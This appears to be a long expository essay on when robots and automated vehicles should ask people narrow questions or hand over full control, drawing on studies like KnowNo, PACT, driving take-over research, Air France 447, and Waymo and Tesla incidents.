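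This works because the new task can be treated as the hundredth case. If it comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions. It therefore has an 85% chance of landing in one of the first 85, and whenever it does, the correct option is in the set. The model's probabilities don't have to be accurate for this to hold. A worse model gives the correct options lower probabilities during calibration, so the robot keeps more options and asks more often.

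To use the cost rule, a designer has to set a penalty for each mistake and each interruption. Conformal prediction requires only an error rate, but it treats all mistakes alike, so heating a metal bowl counts the same as heating the wrong plastic one. A designer can compensate by permitting fewer errors in dangerous tasks. At an error rate of 5%, the method would take the 95th smallest score. If that score were 0.92, the robot would keep every option with a probability of at least 0.08, and the question would include the metal bowl.

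### How much help KnowNo saved

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler method that adds up the model's probabilities, starting with the most likely option, until they pass a chosen total. They adjusted the simpler method so that both chose correct plans equally often, then counted how often each needed help. In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food for a simulated person whose tastes it only partly knew. In another, a mobile robot in an office kitchen followed ambiguous instructions, such as a request to throw away something rotten without saying which item.

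| | Sorting food | Kitchen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Help with KnowNo | 58% of steps | 67% of tasks |
| Help with the simpler method | 72% of steps | 81% of tasks |
| Task success with KnowNo | 74% | 76% |
| Task success with the simpler method | 72% | 75% |
| Task success with no help | 38% | 51% |

KnowNo reduced the rate of human help by 14 percentage points in both experiments, with about the same success rate. In simulation, the reduction reached 24% at some success levels. The food-sorting robot still needed help at least once in 92% of its trials, so the person had fewer questions to answer but could rarely leave the robot to finish alone.

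In another test without the physical robot, an older language model, GPT-3.5, favoured the last letters in the list whatever they stood for. KnowNo still chose the correct plan 87% of the time, but it needed help in 86% of tasks.

### When the guarantee fails

In the kitchen experiment, KnowNo chose correct plans 87% of the time, above the 85% target, but completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee applies to completing the task only if the robot can carry out the plan it chooses. Ren and colleagues also assume that the description given to the language model includes the relevant objects and that people answer faithfully. *LBAP* (2024), a later method, considers whether an action is feasible, so that the robot's confidence better matches its chance of completing the task.

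The 85% is also an average over many possible sets of calibration cases. With only 99 cases, the true rate for a particular robot could easily be 80% or 90%. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a stricter cut-off to be 99% sure of reaching the target. Labelling the cases took one and a half to four hours, which seems modest for a robot that will do the same kind of work for months.

A changed environment is a more serious problem. The argument about the hundredth case works only if the new task comes from the same source as the others, and a robot calibrated in one kitchen may work in another with different bowls and habits. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, write that such guarantees "collapse" when the environment changes. That may be too strong for small changes. *C-GRPO* (2026), a paper on language models rather than robots, gives a limit on how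 far the guarantee can fall, which depends on how much the new tasks differ statistically from the calibration cases. If no event's probability changes by more than 10 percentage points, an 85% guarantee can fall to 75% at worst. In the paper's tests, a model calibrated on school mathematics stayed well above the theoretical limit even on much harder questions from other subjects. But a designer will rarely know how much a new kitchen differs from the one used for calibration.

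The machine can also cause the change itself. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) deals with systems whose updates to their safety margins alter their behaviour, and therefore the situations they meet. A household robot that learns from its owner's answers could have a similar problem, and may need new calibration cases as it improves.

Tasks with several steps need a different calculation. If a robot has an 85% chance of getting each of five steps right, and the errors are independent, its chance of getting all five right is only 44%. In practice the steps usually aren't independent, since what the robot does now affects what it sees next. KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole sequences. For each example sequence, it takes the lowest probability the model gave to a correct option at any step, and uses these values to set the cut-off. This restores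 the guarantee for the whole task, but it lowers the cut-off, so the robot keeps more options and asks more questions.

Finally, the language model may leave the correct option, such as the ceramic bowl, off its list, and then no cut-off can put it in the set. KnowNo therefore adds "an option not listed here" to the list. When that choice passes the cut-off and is correct, the person has to say what the robot should do, which takes more work than choosing between two bowls. If the robot can't do what the person says, handing over the task becomes a third choice.

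### Working with a limited number of questions

So far, this section has treated each decision to ask separately. But if a household robot may ask only a few questions a day, a question at breakfast can use up one that it needs at dinner. Suppose the robot has one question left. Guessing now has an expected loss of 3, and the robot expects to face a decision this afternoon where guessing would have an expected loss of 5. If an answer would remove either loss completely, the robot should guess now and save the question. Near the end of the day, it can ask about smaller things, because unused questions don't carry over to the next day.

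In *PACT*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested robots with daily limits on questions in five simulated homes with ten simulated people, each with their own personality and routine. Each day had twelve hourly steps, from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. In some runs the robot helped the same person for five days, and in others it rotated among three people over nine day-long segments. At each step it watched what the person was doing and tried to work out how to help. It could ask what the person was trying to achieve, what help they needed, or both, until it reached the limit.

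The main version learned when to ask through reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour according to rewards. If c is the cost of a question, the rewards were:

- 1 for acting without asking when that was correct;
- 1 − c for asking a necessary question;
- −c for asking an unnecessary question;
- −1 for acting without asking when a question was necessary.

Under these rewards, if p is the probability that the robot can act correctly without asking, acting is worth 2p − 1 on average and asking is worth 1 − p − c, so asking is better when p is below (2 − c)/3. Even if questions carried no penalty (c = 0), a robot considering only the present step would stop asking once it was more than two-thirds sure. That threshold might be reasonable for fetching a cup, but it is too low for choosing somebody's medicine.

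He and colleagues found that robots that could ask questions generally did better than robots that always guessed, but asking more did not reliably help. A version that decided from a prompt with two examples was accurate but asked the most questions, and one with no examples asked often without a matching gain in accuracy. The reinforcement-learning version and another trained to weigh the burden of a question against the harm of an error were accurate with fewer questions. Both often asked more at the start and less as they learned about the person. This is a sensible way to use a limited number of questions, because an early answer about someone's routine can help for several days.

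To compare the methods, He and colleagues divided accuracy by 1 plus the average number of questions per step. A robot that is right 60% of the time and never asks scores 0.60, and so does one that is right 90% of the time and asks a question at every second step. Whether they are equally good depends on what happens when they are wrong, which the measure ignores. The simulated people always answered correctly and never got tired of being asked.

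### Asking too much and asking too little

Real people get tired of being asked things repeatedly, as Fong and colleagues saw when a volunteer ignored their robot's constant questions about its battery. Each question is therefore more of a burden than the last, and a robot that asks too often may get no answer when it needs one.

Asking too little can also make more work for people, because they have to watch for trouble themselves. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, had 20 people supervise a four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area. The participants also had to check objects that the robot had detected, so they could not watch it all the time. When it got stuck, they could place a waypoint for it to drive to, which is more than a narrow question asks of them. Each person did three ten-minute sessions, in random order:

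| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The fixed rule sent an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10. The learned policy drew on 134 earlier simulated exploration runs. It tended to send alerts when the robot was unlikely to make progress alone and a person could probably help. The second condition matters because an interruption takes a person's attention even when they can't help.

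People reported the highest workload when the robot never alerted them. Some said that alerts spared them from monitoring it constantly. The learned policy did not significantly change how much people trusted the robot or how useful they found its alerts. Most participants were novices, so the results may differ for professional operators.

In *Learning When to Ask for Help*, Igbinedion and Karaman (2023) directly varied the penalty for requesting help. Their simulated robot had to reach a point in an unfamiliar building, and a route-planning program stood in for the human expert. Each request handed over the next movement, so this too was more than a narrow question, but the experiment shows how quickly the benefit of help can shrink.

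| Penalty for requesting help | Share of actions by the expert | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 96% |
| Medium | 30% | 91% |
| High | 13% | 62% |
| Robot works alone | 0% | 52% |

Lowering the penalty from high to medium raised the help rate by 17 percentage points and the success rate by 29. Removing the penalty raised the help rate by another 41 points but the success rate by only 5. Whether those last 5 points are worth the extra help depends on the task. A delivery robot that fails to find a room can try again, but a robot carrying blood to an operating theatre may not have time.

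Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé III (2021), in *A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information*, also trained a robot to weigh the penalty for asking against the penalty for failing. In unfamiliar simulated buildings, the robot succeeded up to seven times as often with help as without it. The simulated assistant always knew the robot's location and the best route, so more help probably couldn't have improved the result much.

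### Robots that are confidently wrong

A serious objection to tuning a robot to ask rarely is that it will ask when it is unsure, but its most harmful mistakes may come when it is sure and wrong. It asks no question in those cases, so nobody knows there was anything to check. A designer reading the logs will see every unnecessary question but few of the necessary ones the robot never asked, and may be tempted to reduce the number of questions further.

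Pathak and Krishna found good evidence for this concern. They gave six fairly small, openly available models images of a robot's failed attempts and asked for the cause. None diagnosed failed grasps from the images more accurately than always guessing the most common cause would have, and their stated confidence did not indicate when they were right. One model, Cosmos-Reason2, reported 100% confidence on every failed grasp, even when it answered that the cause could not be determined. When the researchers told it to ask whenever its chance of being right was below the threshold, it asked only 11% of the time. It should have asked every time, because it was right only about 31% of the time. The rule was correct, but it failed because the model overestimated its chance of being right.

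The penalty for asking a question also had little effect on how often the models asked. Three of them asked every time or nearly every time, whether the penalty was 1 or 10, while another asked in fewer than 30% of cases even when the penalty was low. Larger models may do better, but Pathak and Krishna did not test any.

Conformal prediction protects against the worst cases of false confidence. Suppose a model always gives one option a probability of 100% but is right in only 40 of the 99 calibration cases. In the other 59, the correct option has a probability of zero and therefore a score of 1. The 85th smallest score is then 1, so the robot keeps every option and always asks.

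But if the same model is right in 90 of the 99 cases, the 85th smallest score is 0. The robot then keeps only its top-ranked option and never asks. It will be wrong without warning in about one case in eleven, which is within the permitted error rate of 15%.

The errors the guarantee permits can also be concentrated in the decisions the robot makes alone. In KnowNo's kitchen experiment, the robot needed help in 67% of tasks and chose the wrong plan in 13%. If all the wrong plans had been among the 33% of tasks where it did not ask, about 40% of its unassisted decisions would have been wrong. This is the worst case, not a measured result, but the guarantee allows it.

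A low number of questions is poor evidence that a robot works well unless someone has also measured how often it is wrong when it doesn't ask. Pathak and Krishna recommend basing the decision to ask on the robot's measured accuracy for each kind of failure instead of on its stated confidence. They also suggest that the robot check its other sensors before interrupting anyone. In their simulation, a simple program identified the cause of a failed grasp 99% of the time from the arm's force readings, compared with 55% from camera images.

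The accuracy figures will go out of date as the robot's surroundings change. The robot can help keep them current by asking about a small random sample of the decisions it is confident about. For example, it might make 1,000 such decisions in a month and ask about 50 of them. If people find that 5 of the 50 were wrong, its error rate when confident is probably near 10%. Most of the 50 questions will seem unnecessary to the people who answer them.

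## What does a full handover cost?

In a full handover, the person has to stop what they were doing, figure out what is going on and take the controls. If they aren't near the robot, they also have to work through a camera and a network. When the problem has passed, they have to give the task back to the robot.

### Getting the person's attention

Most measurements of the first few seconds of a handover come from cars that drive themselves but rely on someone in the driver's seat to take over when the system reaches its limits. Take-over time runs from the car's request, or from the event that makes a take-over necessary, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button to take control. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average take-over time was 2.72 seconds, in which a car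 at 100 km/h travels about 76 metres.

The average depends on how the car alerts the driver and what the driver was doing. The table gives differences between conditions within the same experiments.

| Condition | Change in average take-over time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no other task | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic on the road | +0.49 s |
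| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |
| An alert with sound or vibration, instead of a visual one | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and type of alert each come from five or fewer studies.

The effects of practice and anticipation suggest that experiments make handovers look easier than they are, because a driver who has to take over only twice a year doesn't get the preparation that participants get. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), an experiment at Delft University of Technology, drivers learned about the system's limits and then took over nine times, with 7 seconds' warning each time. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), 37 drivers saw a countdown of 4, 8 or 12 seconds.

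Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and calculated an average take-over time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 take-overs in the cars of four manufacturers. The time was probably so short because the test drivers in those cars were already watching the road.

Averages also don't show how long the slowest people take. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, which the review covers, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a bell curve, about one driver in 40 would need more than 8 seconds. The real share is probably higher, because take-over times have a long tail of slow responses. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that collisions are outliers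 in this distribution.

Warning people earlier helps only up to a point. Drivers with too little time tend to overreact, while drivers with too much may dismiss the request as a false alarm. Drivers also take longer when they have more time. When Politis and colleagues gave drivers a 60-second countdown, the drivers took over after 19.8 seconds on average. Liang and colleagues suggest that the car should predict how long the driver will need in the current situation and add a margin.

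### Working out what is happening

Take-over time ends at the driver's first deliberate action, so it doesn't measure how well they take over. A driver can have both hands on the wheel before they understand why they need to take over.

Some of the time drivers need to take over from an automated car seems to go into understanding the road. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with nothing else to do took over in 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A phone conversation slowed them less than dense traffic did, adding under 0.4 seconds at any traffic level.

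Human-factors researchers call a person in this position "out of the loop". Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied people doing a navigation task with an expert system, a program that can recommend decisions or make them. When the program failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to decide for themselves. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought people most likely lost awareness because they had gone from actively working through the problem to passively following the program's work.

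This is a reason to keep people involved in decisions, but a later experiment suggests that people who only make decisions are worse at taking over when the automation fails. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested 30 people on a simulated control task with different parts of the work automated. In normal running, people benefited most when the machine carried out the actions, as it does when it asks only a question. But when the automation failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions recovered less well. Workload was lower when the machine made the decisions, so deciding takes effort too.

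### Air France 447

An abrupt handover can go badly even when the people are trained, awake and already at the controls. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, reconstructed the flight from its recorders. The captain had left the cockpit about ten minutes before the handover, leaving two co-pilots in charge with the autopilot on.

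At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected. Ice crystals had blocked the airspeed probes, and their readings no longer agreed. The co-pilot in the right-hand seat said he had the controls. The plane began to roll to the right, a stall warning sounded twice, and the speed on one display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The flight control software also switched to a mode with fewer protections.

The co-pilot raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the plane climbed. His colleague read out warning messages in no clear order, then noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. The co-pilot lowered the nose somewhat, but the plane kept climbing. One of the speed displays was correct again after 29 seconds.

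At 2:10:51 the stall warning started again and sounded for 54 seconds. To recover from a stall, a pilot has to lower the nose, but the co-pilot kept raising it. By the time the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the plane was falling at roughly 10,000 feet a minute. The speed readings then became invalid and the stall warning stopped. When the co-pilot did lower the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back, so the right action seemed to set off the alarm. Everyone on board died, and the recordings end 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection.

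The co-pilot took the controls almost at once, so a slow take-over was not the problem. The sequence of events in BEA's *Final Report* (2012) includes control movements that destabilised the flight path and the crew's failure to connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it. According to FlightGlobal, the agency attributed the excessive movements to startle and emotional shock, and said a lack of training in the delicate handling needed at high altitude made them worse.

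Asking a question would not necessarily have been better here. The autopilot had lost the speed readings it relied on and had no plan to offer, so somebody had to fly the plane. But the crew had to take over when the instruments were hardest to interpret.

### Practising only the hard cases

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave people the rest. In an automatic plant, the rest is usually watching the system and taking over when it fails.

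Bainbridge argued that people are badly placed both to monitor an automated machine and to take over from it. They can't pay close attention to a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Manual skill fades without use, and people recall knowledge more easily when they use it often. An operator who has watched a machine for years may therefore control it like a beginner. Yet the machine is likely to fail in unusual conditions, when the operator needs more skill than usual. The most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

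She also noted that people who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A sudden handover leaves no time for this.

Air France 447 fits her argument fairly well. The co-pilot at the controls had 2,936 flying hours, and he had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed four months before the accident. But an autopilot normally flies the plane at that altitude, so he got little practice in flying by hand there during most of those hours.

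Bainbridge's argument also applies to people who answer narrow questions. They answer questions every day but get no practice at driving, so a company that expects them to drive in an emergency has to provide that practice separately.

### Driving through a camera and a network

The drivers and pilots in these studies could at least see out of the window and feel the vehicle move. A remote driver relies on pictures, which take time to arrive, and the driver's commands take time to reach the vehicle.

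Waymo's agents don't drive its cars in traffic. If they did, at Waymo's median network delays, a car going 50 km/h would travel about 4.2 metres between capturing an image and receiving a command based on it from an agent in the United States, and about 6.9 metres if the agent were abroad. The agent's reaction time would add to both distances.

In continuous control, this delay affects every correction. If the car drifts left, the driver sees the drift late, steers right, and may steer too far before seeing the result. They can drive more slowly, or make a small movement and wait to see its effect, but both take time. With a question, the delay occurs only once and is short compared with the time the person needs to answer.

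A limited view also causes trouble. In *Strategies for Human-in-the-Loop Robotic Grasping* (Leeper, Hsiao and colleagues, 2012), people operated a robot's arm from a separate computer. The screen showed live video beside a detailed 3D snapshot that changed only when the operator refreshed it, so some people tried to grasp objects that had already moved. On one task the robot's sensors detected little of a shelf except its front edges, and people found it hard to keep the gripper from hitting the shelf. These problems affected people who gave the robot a single instruction as well as those who controlled every movement.

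### Giving control back

When a handover ends, the machine has to be somewhere it can continue from, and everyone has to know who is in control. *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2021) shows how this can go wrong. In the study, twelve people guided a small wheeled robot through a corridor and offices, looking for hazard signs and toy animals that stood in for disaster victims. They could drive the robot with a joypad or let it navigate by itself.

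In one version, only the person could switch control between themselves and the robot. In another, software could also do this. It compared the robot's speed towards its goal with the speed an ideal route-planner would have chosen, and switched control when the robot fell too far behind. This was useful when the person had stopped driving to write something down.

But people also slowed down for good reasons. Some drove up to a sign to read it, and some had to steer carefully through a narrow gap beside a box. The software treated this as poor progress and took control, and the person took it back. Control switched 15.1 times per run on average, compared with 9.1 when only the person could switch it. Runs in which the software switched more often also took longer, though this may be partly because struggling drivers triggered more switches.

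The pilots of Air France 447 were similarly confused about which of them was in control. About a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the co-pilot in the left-hand seat took priority over the controls, and the other took it back almost immediately without saying so. Two minutes later, both were moving their sticks at once. Asking a narrow question avoids this confusion because the robot stays in control.

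### Comparing full control with narrower input

Leeper and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They assigned 48 people, most of whom knew little about robots, to one of four ways of picking household objects out of clutter. Each person had three ten-minute rounds, one with a pile on a table, one with the same pile among fragile-looking vases, and one with a small shelf.

| What the operator did | What the robot did | Objects grasped per round |
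|---|---|---|
| Dragged the gripper all the way to the object | Followed the mouse | 3.7 |
| Set one waypoint at a time | Moved there in a straight line | 3.1 |
| Chose the final position of the gripper | Planned the movement and avoided obstacles | 6.2 |
| Chose one of the robot's suggested grasps, and adjusted it if necessary | Suggested grasps, planned the movement and avoided obstacles | 6.1 |

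People who left the movement to the robot grasped about two-thirds more objects than those who dragged the gripper, and they caused fewer serious collisions. The robot's planning caused seven of the serious collisions, but it still helped, partly because people found it hard to picture how an arm with joints unlike their own would bend.

The size of the advantage probably depends on the controls. People steered the gripper by dragging rings and arrows with a mouse, and a trained operator with a better device might have done much better. The narrower methods didn't significantly reduce the mental load people reported, although Leeper and colleagues had expected them to.

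Setting waypoints was no better than direct control and may have been slightly worse. The operator still had to avoid the obstacles and also had to wait for each movement to finish, which people found boring. Taking work away from a person seems to help only if it includes the difficult part. The robot's suggested grasps did not help on average either. Some people accepted bad suggestions too readily, and others made good ones worse.

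The experiment by Chiou and colleagues also included runs in which people had to drive the robot the whole way. These runs took 366 seconds on average, compared with 328 when the person could choose to let the robot navigate. People also reported a higher workload when they had to drive, scoring 38.9 on a standard questionnaire, compared with 25.9 when they could choose. When the software could also take control, runs averaged 350 seconds, which was not reliably different from either of the other times.

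The software had done better in an earlier simulation with 16 people, who finished in 374 seconds when both they and the software could switch and 419 seconds when only they could. But they had done the person-only runs seven months earlier, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Neither experiment directly tested narrow questions. A person who let the robot navigate still picked its destination and watched its progress.

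In the 2024 evaluation from the Technical University of Munich, full control of a road vehicle was faster than trajectory guidance. This is the clearest case of full control being faster for road vehicles, but a single study is weak evidence of how large the difference would be in ordinary traffic.

With direct control, a person can also move a robot into places its planner would not allow. Leeper and colleagues give the example of a bowl at the back of a cabinet, where the planner's rules against collisions would prevent a grasp.

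### Doesn't a question need awareness too?

A person who answers a question, like one who takes over the task, has not been following the situation. They may have been helping a different car ten seconds earlier, and they have to work out what they are looking at before they can judge it. If rebuilding situation awareness is the main burden of a handover, asking a question instead might save less than it seems to.

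A person answering one question still has to understand the scene, but only the part that bears on that judgement. If the question is whether a lane is closed, they don't have to track a motorcycle coming up behind, because the car is doing that. Asking a question saves less effort when several questions about the same stretch of road go to different people, because each of them has to work out the situation afresh.

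How much information the person needs also depends on the judgement they have to make. A still image is often enough for what Endsley calls perception, and sometimes for comprehension. To project what will happen next, the person usually needs a history of events, because one image can't show which way something is moving or what somebody has just done.

| Judgement | What the person probably needs to see |
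|---|---|
| Is the object in the road an empty bag? | One clear image |
| Do the cones close this lane? | One image wide enough to show where the cones lead |
| Are the warning lights at the railway crossing flashing? | Video longer than one flash, since a still may catch the lights while they are dark |
| Is the police officer waving this car through? | The whole gesture, and who it was aimed at |
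| Is the delivery van about to leave? | The last several seconds, including anyone getting in or out |
| Has the oncoming driver given way? | The recent movements of both vehicles |

A robot can record what happens before it needs help. A car that stores the last 30 seconds of video can send the relevant ten with its question, showing the person what a driver called in suddenly would have missed. But watching the clip takes time, and a judgement that takes two seconds with a still image might take twelve with video. If the car is in the middle of a street party and the person has to judge whether the crowd is becoming hostile, even a minute of video may be too little, and they may need to watch for nearly as long as if they were driving.

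## When is a full handover necessary?

A full handover is necessary when no answer to a narrow question, even an immediate one, would let the machine continue safely, and stopping isn't good enough either. This can happen under five conditions, and a single incident often meets more than one.

### The machine has no useful plan

On 30 August 2025, a grass fire closed Interstate 280 in Woodside, California, in both directions. Highway patrol officers escorted stranded southbound drivers the wrong way back to an exit. The Almanac reported that one of the stranded vehicles was a Waymo robotaxi carrying a passenger. It first tried to keep driving south, and a driver behind it later filmed it reversing. Eventually an officer called Waymo's dispatchers, who authorised him to take the wheel. He drove the car off the freeway to a park-and-ride, and Waymo had it towed.

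TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* quotes a Waymo employee, apparently speaking about the same fire, as saying "our car is not able to turn around". The car could physically make the trip, since the officer drove it out, but its software apparently had no plan for driving the wrong way down a freeway. This is a case of incapability, because the car would still have been stuck even if an operator had correctly answered every question about the fire.

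A question was enough for the car in Motional's blocked pick-up lane, because it only needed a person to make a choice. A question would also have been enough on I-280 if the car had been able to turn round and had only been unsure whether the officers wanted it to.

When a machine can't do a task, handing it over helps only if the person can do it. The Austin Chronicle reported that in October 2025 a Waymo at a fire scene in Austin backed over a hose and remained stuck after the hose filled with pressurised water. A person at the wheel might not have been able to free it either.

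### The machine has misunderstood the situation

Sometimes a machine has several plans it can carry out, but they are all bad because it is wrong about what is happening. Highway patrol officers in California hold traffic back with rolling road blocks, in which a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes with its lights on. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a Waymo that tried to drive past one. In November 2026 the company recalled its cars for a software update to handle closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic.

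A car that mistakes the patrol car for a slow vehicle might ask whether to pass on the left or the right, and both answers would be wrong. It might also be too confident to ask. But if an operator saw the scene, "stay behind the patrol car" would probably be enough, because the car has made only one mistake and can drive normally once somebody corrects it.

A handover is necessary when an error affects everything the machine does next, as when Air France 447's autopilot lost its speed readings. But a machine with a faulty model of the world may not detect the fault, so it needs some independent sign of trouble, or a person has to be able to start the handover.

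In *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025) tested one such sign on a surgical robot. The robot had learned in simulation to pull soft tissue into a desired shape. It used five neural networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. Each network proposed a movement, and the robot followed the average. Strong disagreement between the networks might mean that the tissue was unlike anything in the training data.

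The amount of disagreement was a poor predictor of whether the robot would fail. The change in disagreement at the first step was a much better one, because disagreement tended to fall more sharply in trials that later succeeded. The researchers used 30 trials to set a threshold for this drop. If disagreement did not fall far enough, the robot asked for help and a person finished the task with the surgeon's controls.

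The robot needed a way to detect trouble because it succeeded in all 20 trials that resembled its training, but in only 1 of 15 that did not, such as those with an unfamiliar tissue shape. The main test used 40 trials on pieces of chicken and beef. The table shows the results when the robot relied on disagreement about where to move.

| | Robot could do the task alone | Robot would have failed alone |
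|---|---|---|
| Robot kept the task | 15 | 2 |
| Robot handed over | 4 | 19 |

On its own, the robot failed in 52.5% of trials. Handovers cut the failure rate to 5%, leaving only the two failures the robot did not detect. When the researchers also used disagreement about how to rotate the tissue, the robot missed only one failure but handed over 29 times instead of 23.

These are good results for a robot trained only in simulation. But the tissue was not in a living patient, and the trials did not measure how well a surgeon would take over in the middle of other work.

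### The judgement depends on each movement

A person needs the controls if they have to see or feel the result of one movement before they can choose the next. When the surgical robot handed over, telling it which way to pull would not have helped much, because soft tissue stretches and folds, so the right second movement depends on what the first one did. The robot could have asked "A little further?" after every millimetre, but the person would still have made all the judgements, with a pause after each.

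Some of the robot's failures may not have required a full handover. In several trials, it was holding the tissue in a bad place. A person could perhaps have marked a better place on the camera image and left the pulling to the robot, much as some operators in Leeper and colleagues' study did with household objects. Thompson and colleagues did not compare the two approaches.

In May 2026, a Tesla robotaxi in Houston stopped on a dead-end road and needed help to get out. According to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026), the car went onto a grassy slope while a remote operator was helping it, then hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph as the operator tried to recover it. Getting a car off a slope takes small movements, each of which depends on how the car responded to the last, so direct control was reasonable. But a remote operator can't feel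 the wheels slip or get out to look in the grass, so someone standing beside the car might have been a better person to take over.

### The situation changes too quickly for questions

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl ran into the road between two stopped vehicles near a school in Santa Monica, California. A Waymo approaching at 17 mph braked but hit her, causing minor injuries, according to the preliminary account in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

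The car had to brake by itself. At 17 mph, a car travels about 38 metres in five seconds, so no remote assistant could have answered a question in time. A handover would also have been too slow, since even people in the driver's seat usually need a few seconds to take over.

So the speed of events makes a handover necessary only when they change too quickly for the robot to ask one question after another, but slowly enough for a person to take control before the difficult part begins. The officer on I-280 was probably in this position. He had time to get into the car, and once he was driving, he could respond to each vehicle turning round as he saw it.

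After the collision in Santa Monica, the situation was no longer changing quickly. A remote assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb. The car could do the driving, so the assistant only had to tell it where to go.

### A person has to act

Sometimes a machine could do the next step, but the law or the limits of somebody's consent require a person to do it. Suppose a program is buying a train ticket on the web. It can find the train, fill in the form and ask the traveller whether £60 is acceptable. If the traveller has already allowed it to use a stored card, the program can complete the purchase once the traveller says yes. But if the bank requires the cardholder to enter a password, the program should hand over that page, because a program that knows the password could approve the next payment too.

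A full handover may also be necessary at emergency scenes, where police officers can order vehicles out of the way and may have to move a vehicle themselves if it doesn't respond. According to Futurism, Waymo gave emergency workers a way to switch off its driving system at their request. The company does not want this to become the usual way to move its cars.

An officer used this method in Austin on 1 March 2026. Shortly after 2 a.m., a Waymo attempting a U-turn stopped across the street in front of an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. The ambulance had to take another route.

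An officer drove the car into a parking garage, though early reports left some doubt about this. Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026), published the next day, described an officer talking to the company through the car's speakers, after which the car drove into the garage. According to a later Axios report, *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators*, the officer scanned a QR code on the side of the car to contact Waymo and got into the front seat about 30 seconds later. He then took nearly a minute, while in contact with Waymo, to switch off the automated driving system and drive away. The Texas Tribune (2026) also reported that an officer drove the car, and that he moved it within a minute and a half of arriving. Waymo said the whole episode lasted less than three minutes, and the ambulance service said it had no significant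 effect on patient care.

It is less certain that the officer had to drive. Axios described the car as stuck between two things it was trying to do, which sounds more like ambiguity than inability. A remote assistant might have settled it with a suggestion. But people were waiting for ambulances, so the officer had good reason not to wait and find out.

Remote assistance did work for other cars that night. At a nearby junction, firefighters found four or five Waymos in a queue with ambulances backing up behind them. Police and firefighters tried for several minutes to direct the cars with hand signals, without success, The Austin Chronicle reports. The cars moved after the responders contacted remote assistance. They apparently needed someone to tell them to go, but that help came several minutes late.

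### Handing over only part of the task

A person can take only part of the control and give it back before the job is finished. Designers can limit a handover to one step, one area, a low speed or a short period.

The CoBots at Carnegie Mellon University carry packages and guide visitors round a building, but they have no arms, so they hand over one step: pressing the button for a lift. According to MIT Technology Review, a CoBot asks the person with it to press the button for the seventh floor, then to press the robot's "done" button when they arrive. If nobody is near, it emails the office for help. The robot still finds the way and makes the delivery. The robots have completed tens of thousands of hours of work in total, though people have sometimes found their requests irritating.

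When Tug, a hospital delivery robot from Aethon, got stuck, it contacted a support worker, who piloted it remotely all the way to its destination. This may have been simpler to build, but the worker had to drive the rest of the route as well as get the robot past the obstacle.

Thompson and colleagues also tried a task for two robot arms, in which a person always controlled the left arm and the robot controlled the right one until it needed help. In ten trials, the robot handed over the right arm seven times when using the position threshold, though only one handover was necessary, and once when using the rotation threshold, in the trial that needed it. A threshold that works for one task may therefore need adjusting for another, even with the same robot.

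For cars, the clearest limits on a full handover are in the letters that Interiano and others wrote to Senator Markey in early 2026. In its letter of 26 March, Tesla says direct control is used only after everything else has failed. An operator can first give the car advice, change its destination, restart its systems or move it a short distance forwards or backwards. Waymo's tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road is much more limited.

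| | Tesla's direct control | Waymo's shoulder tool |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it | Move a stopped car from the adjacent lane fully onto the shoulder |
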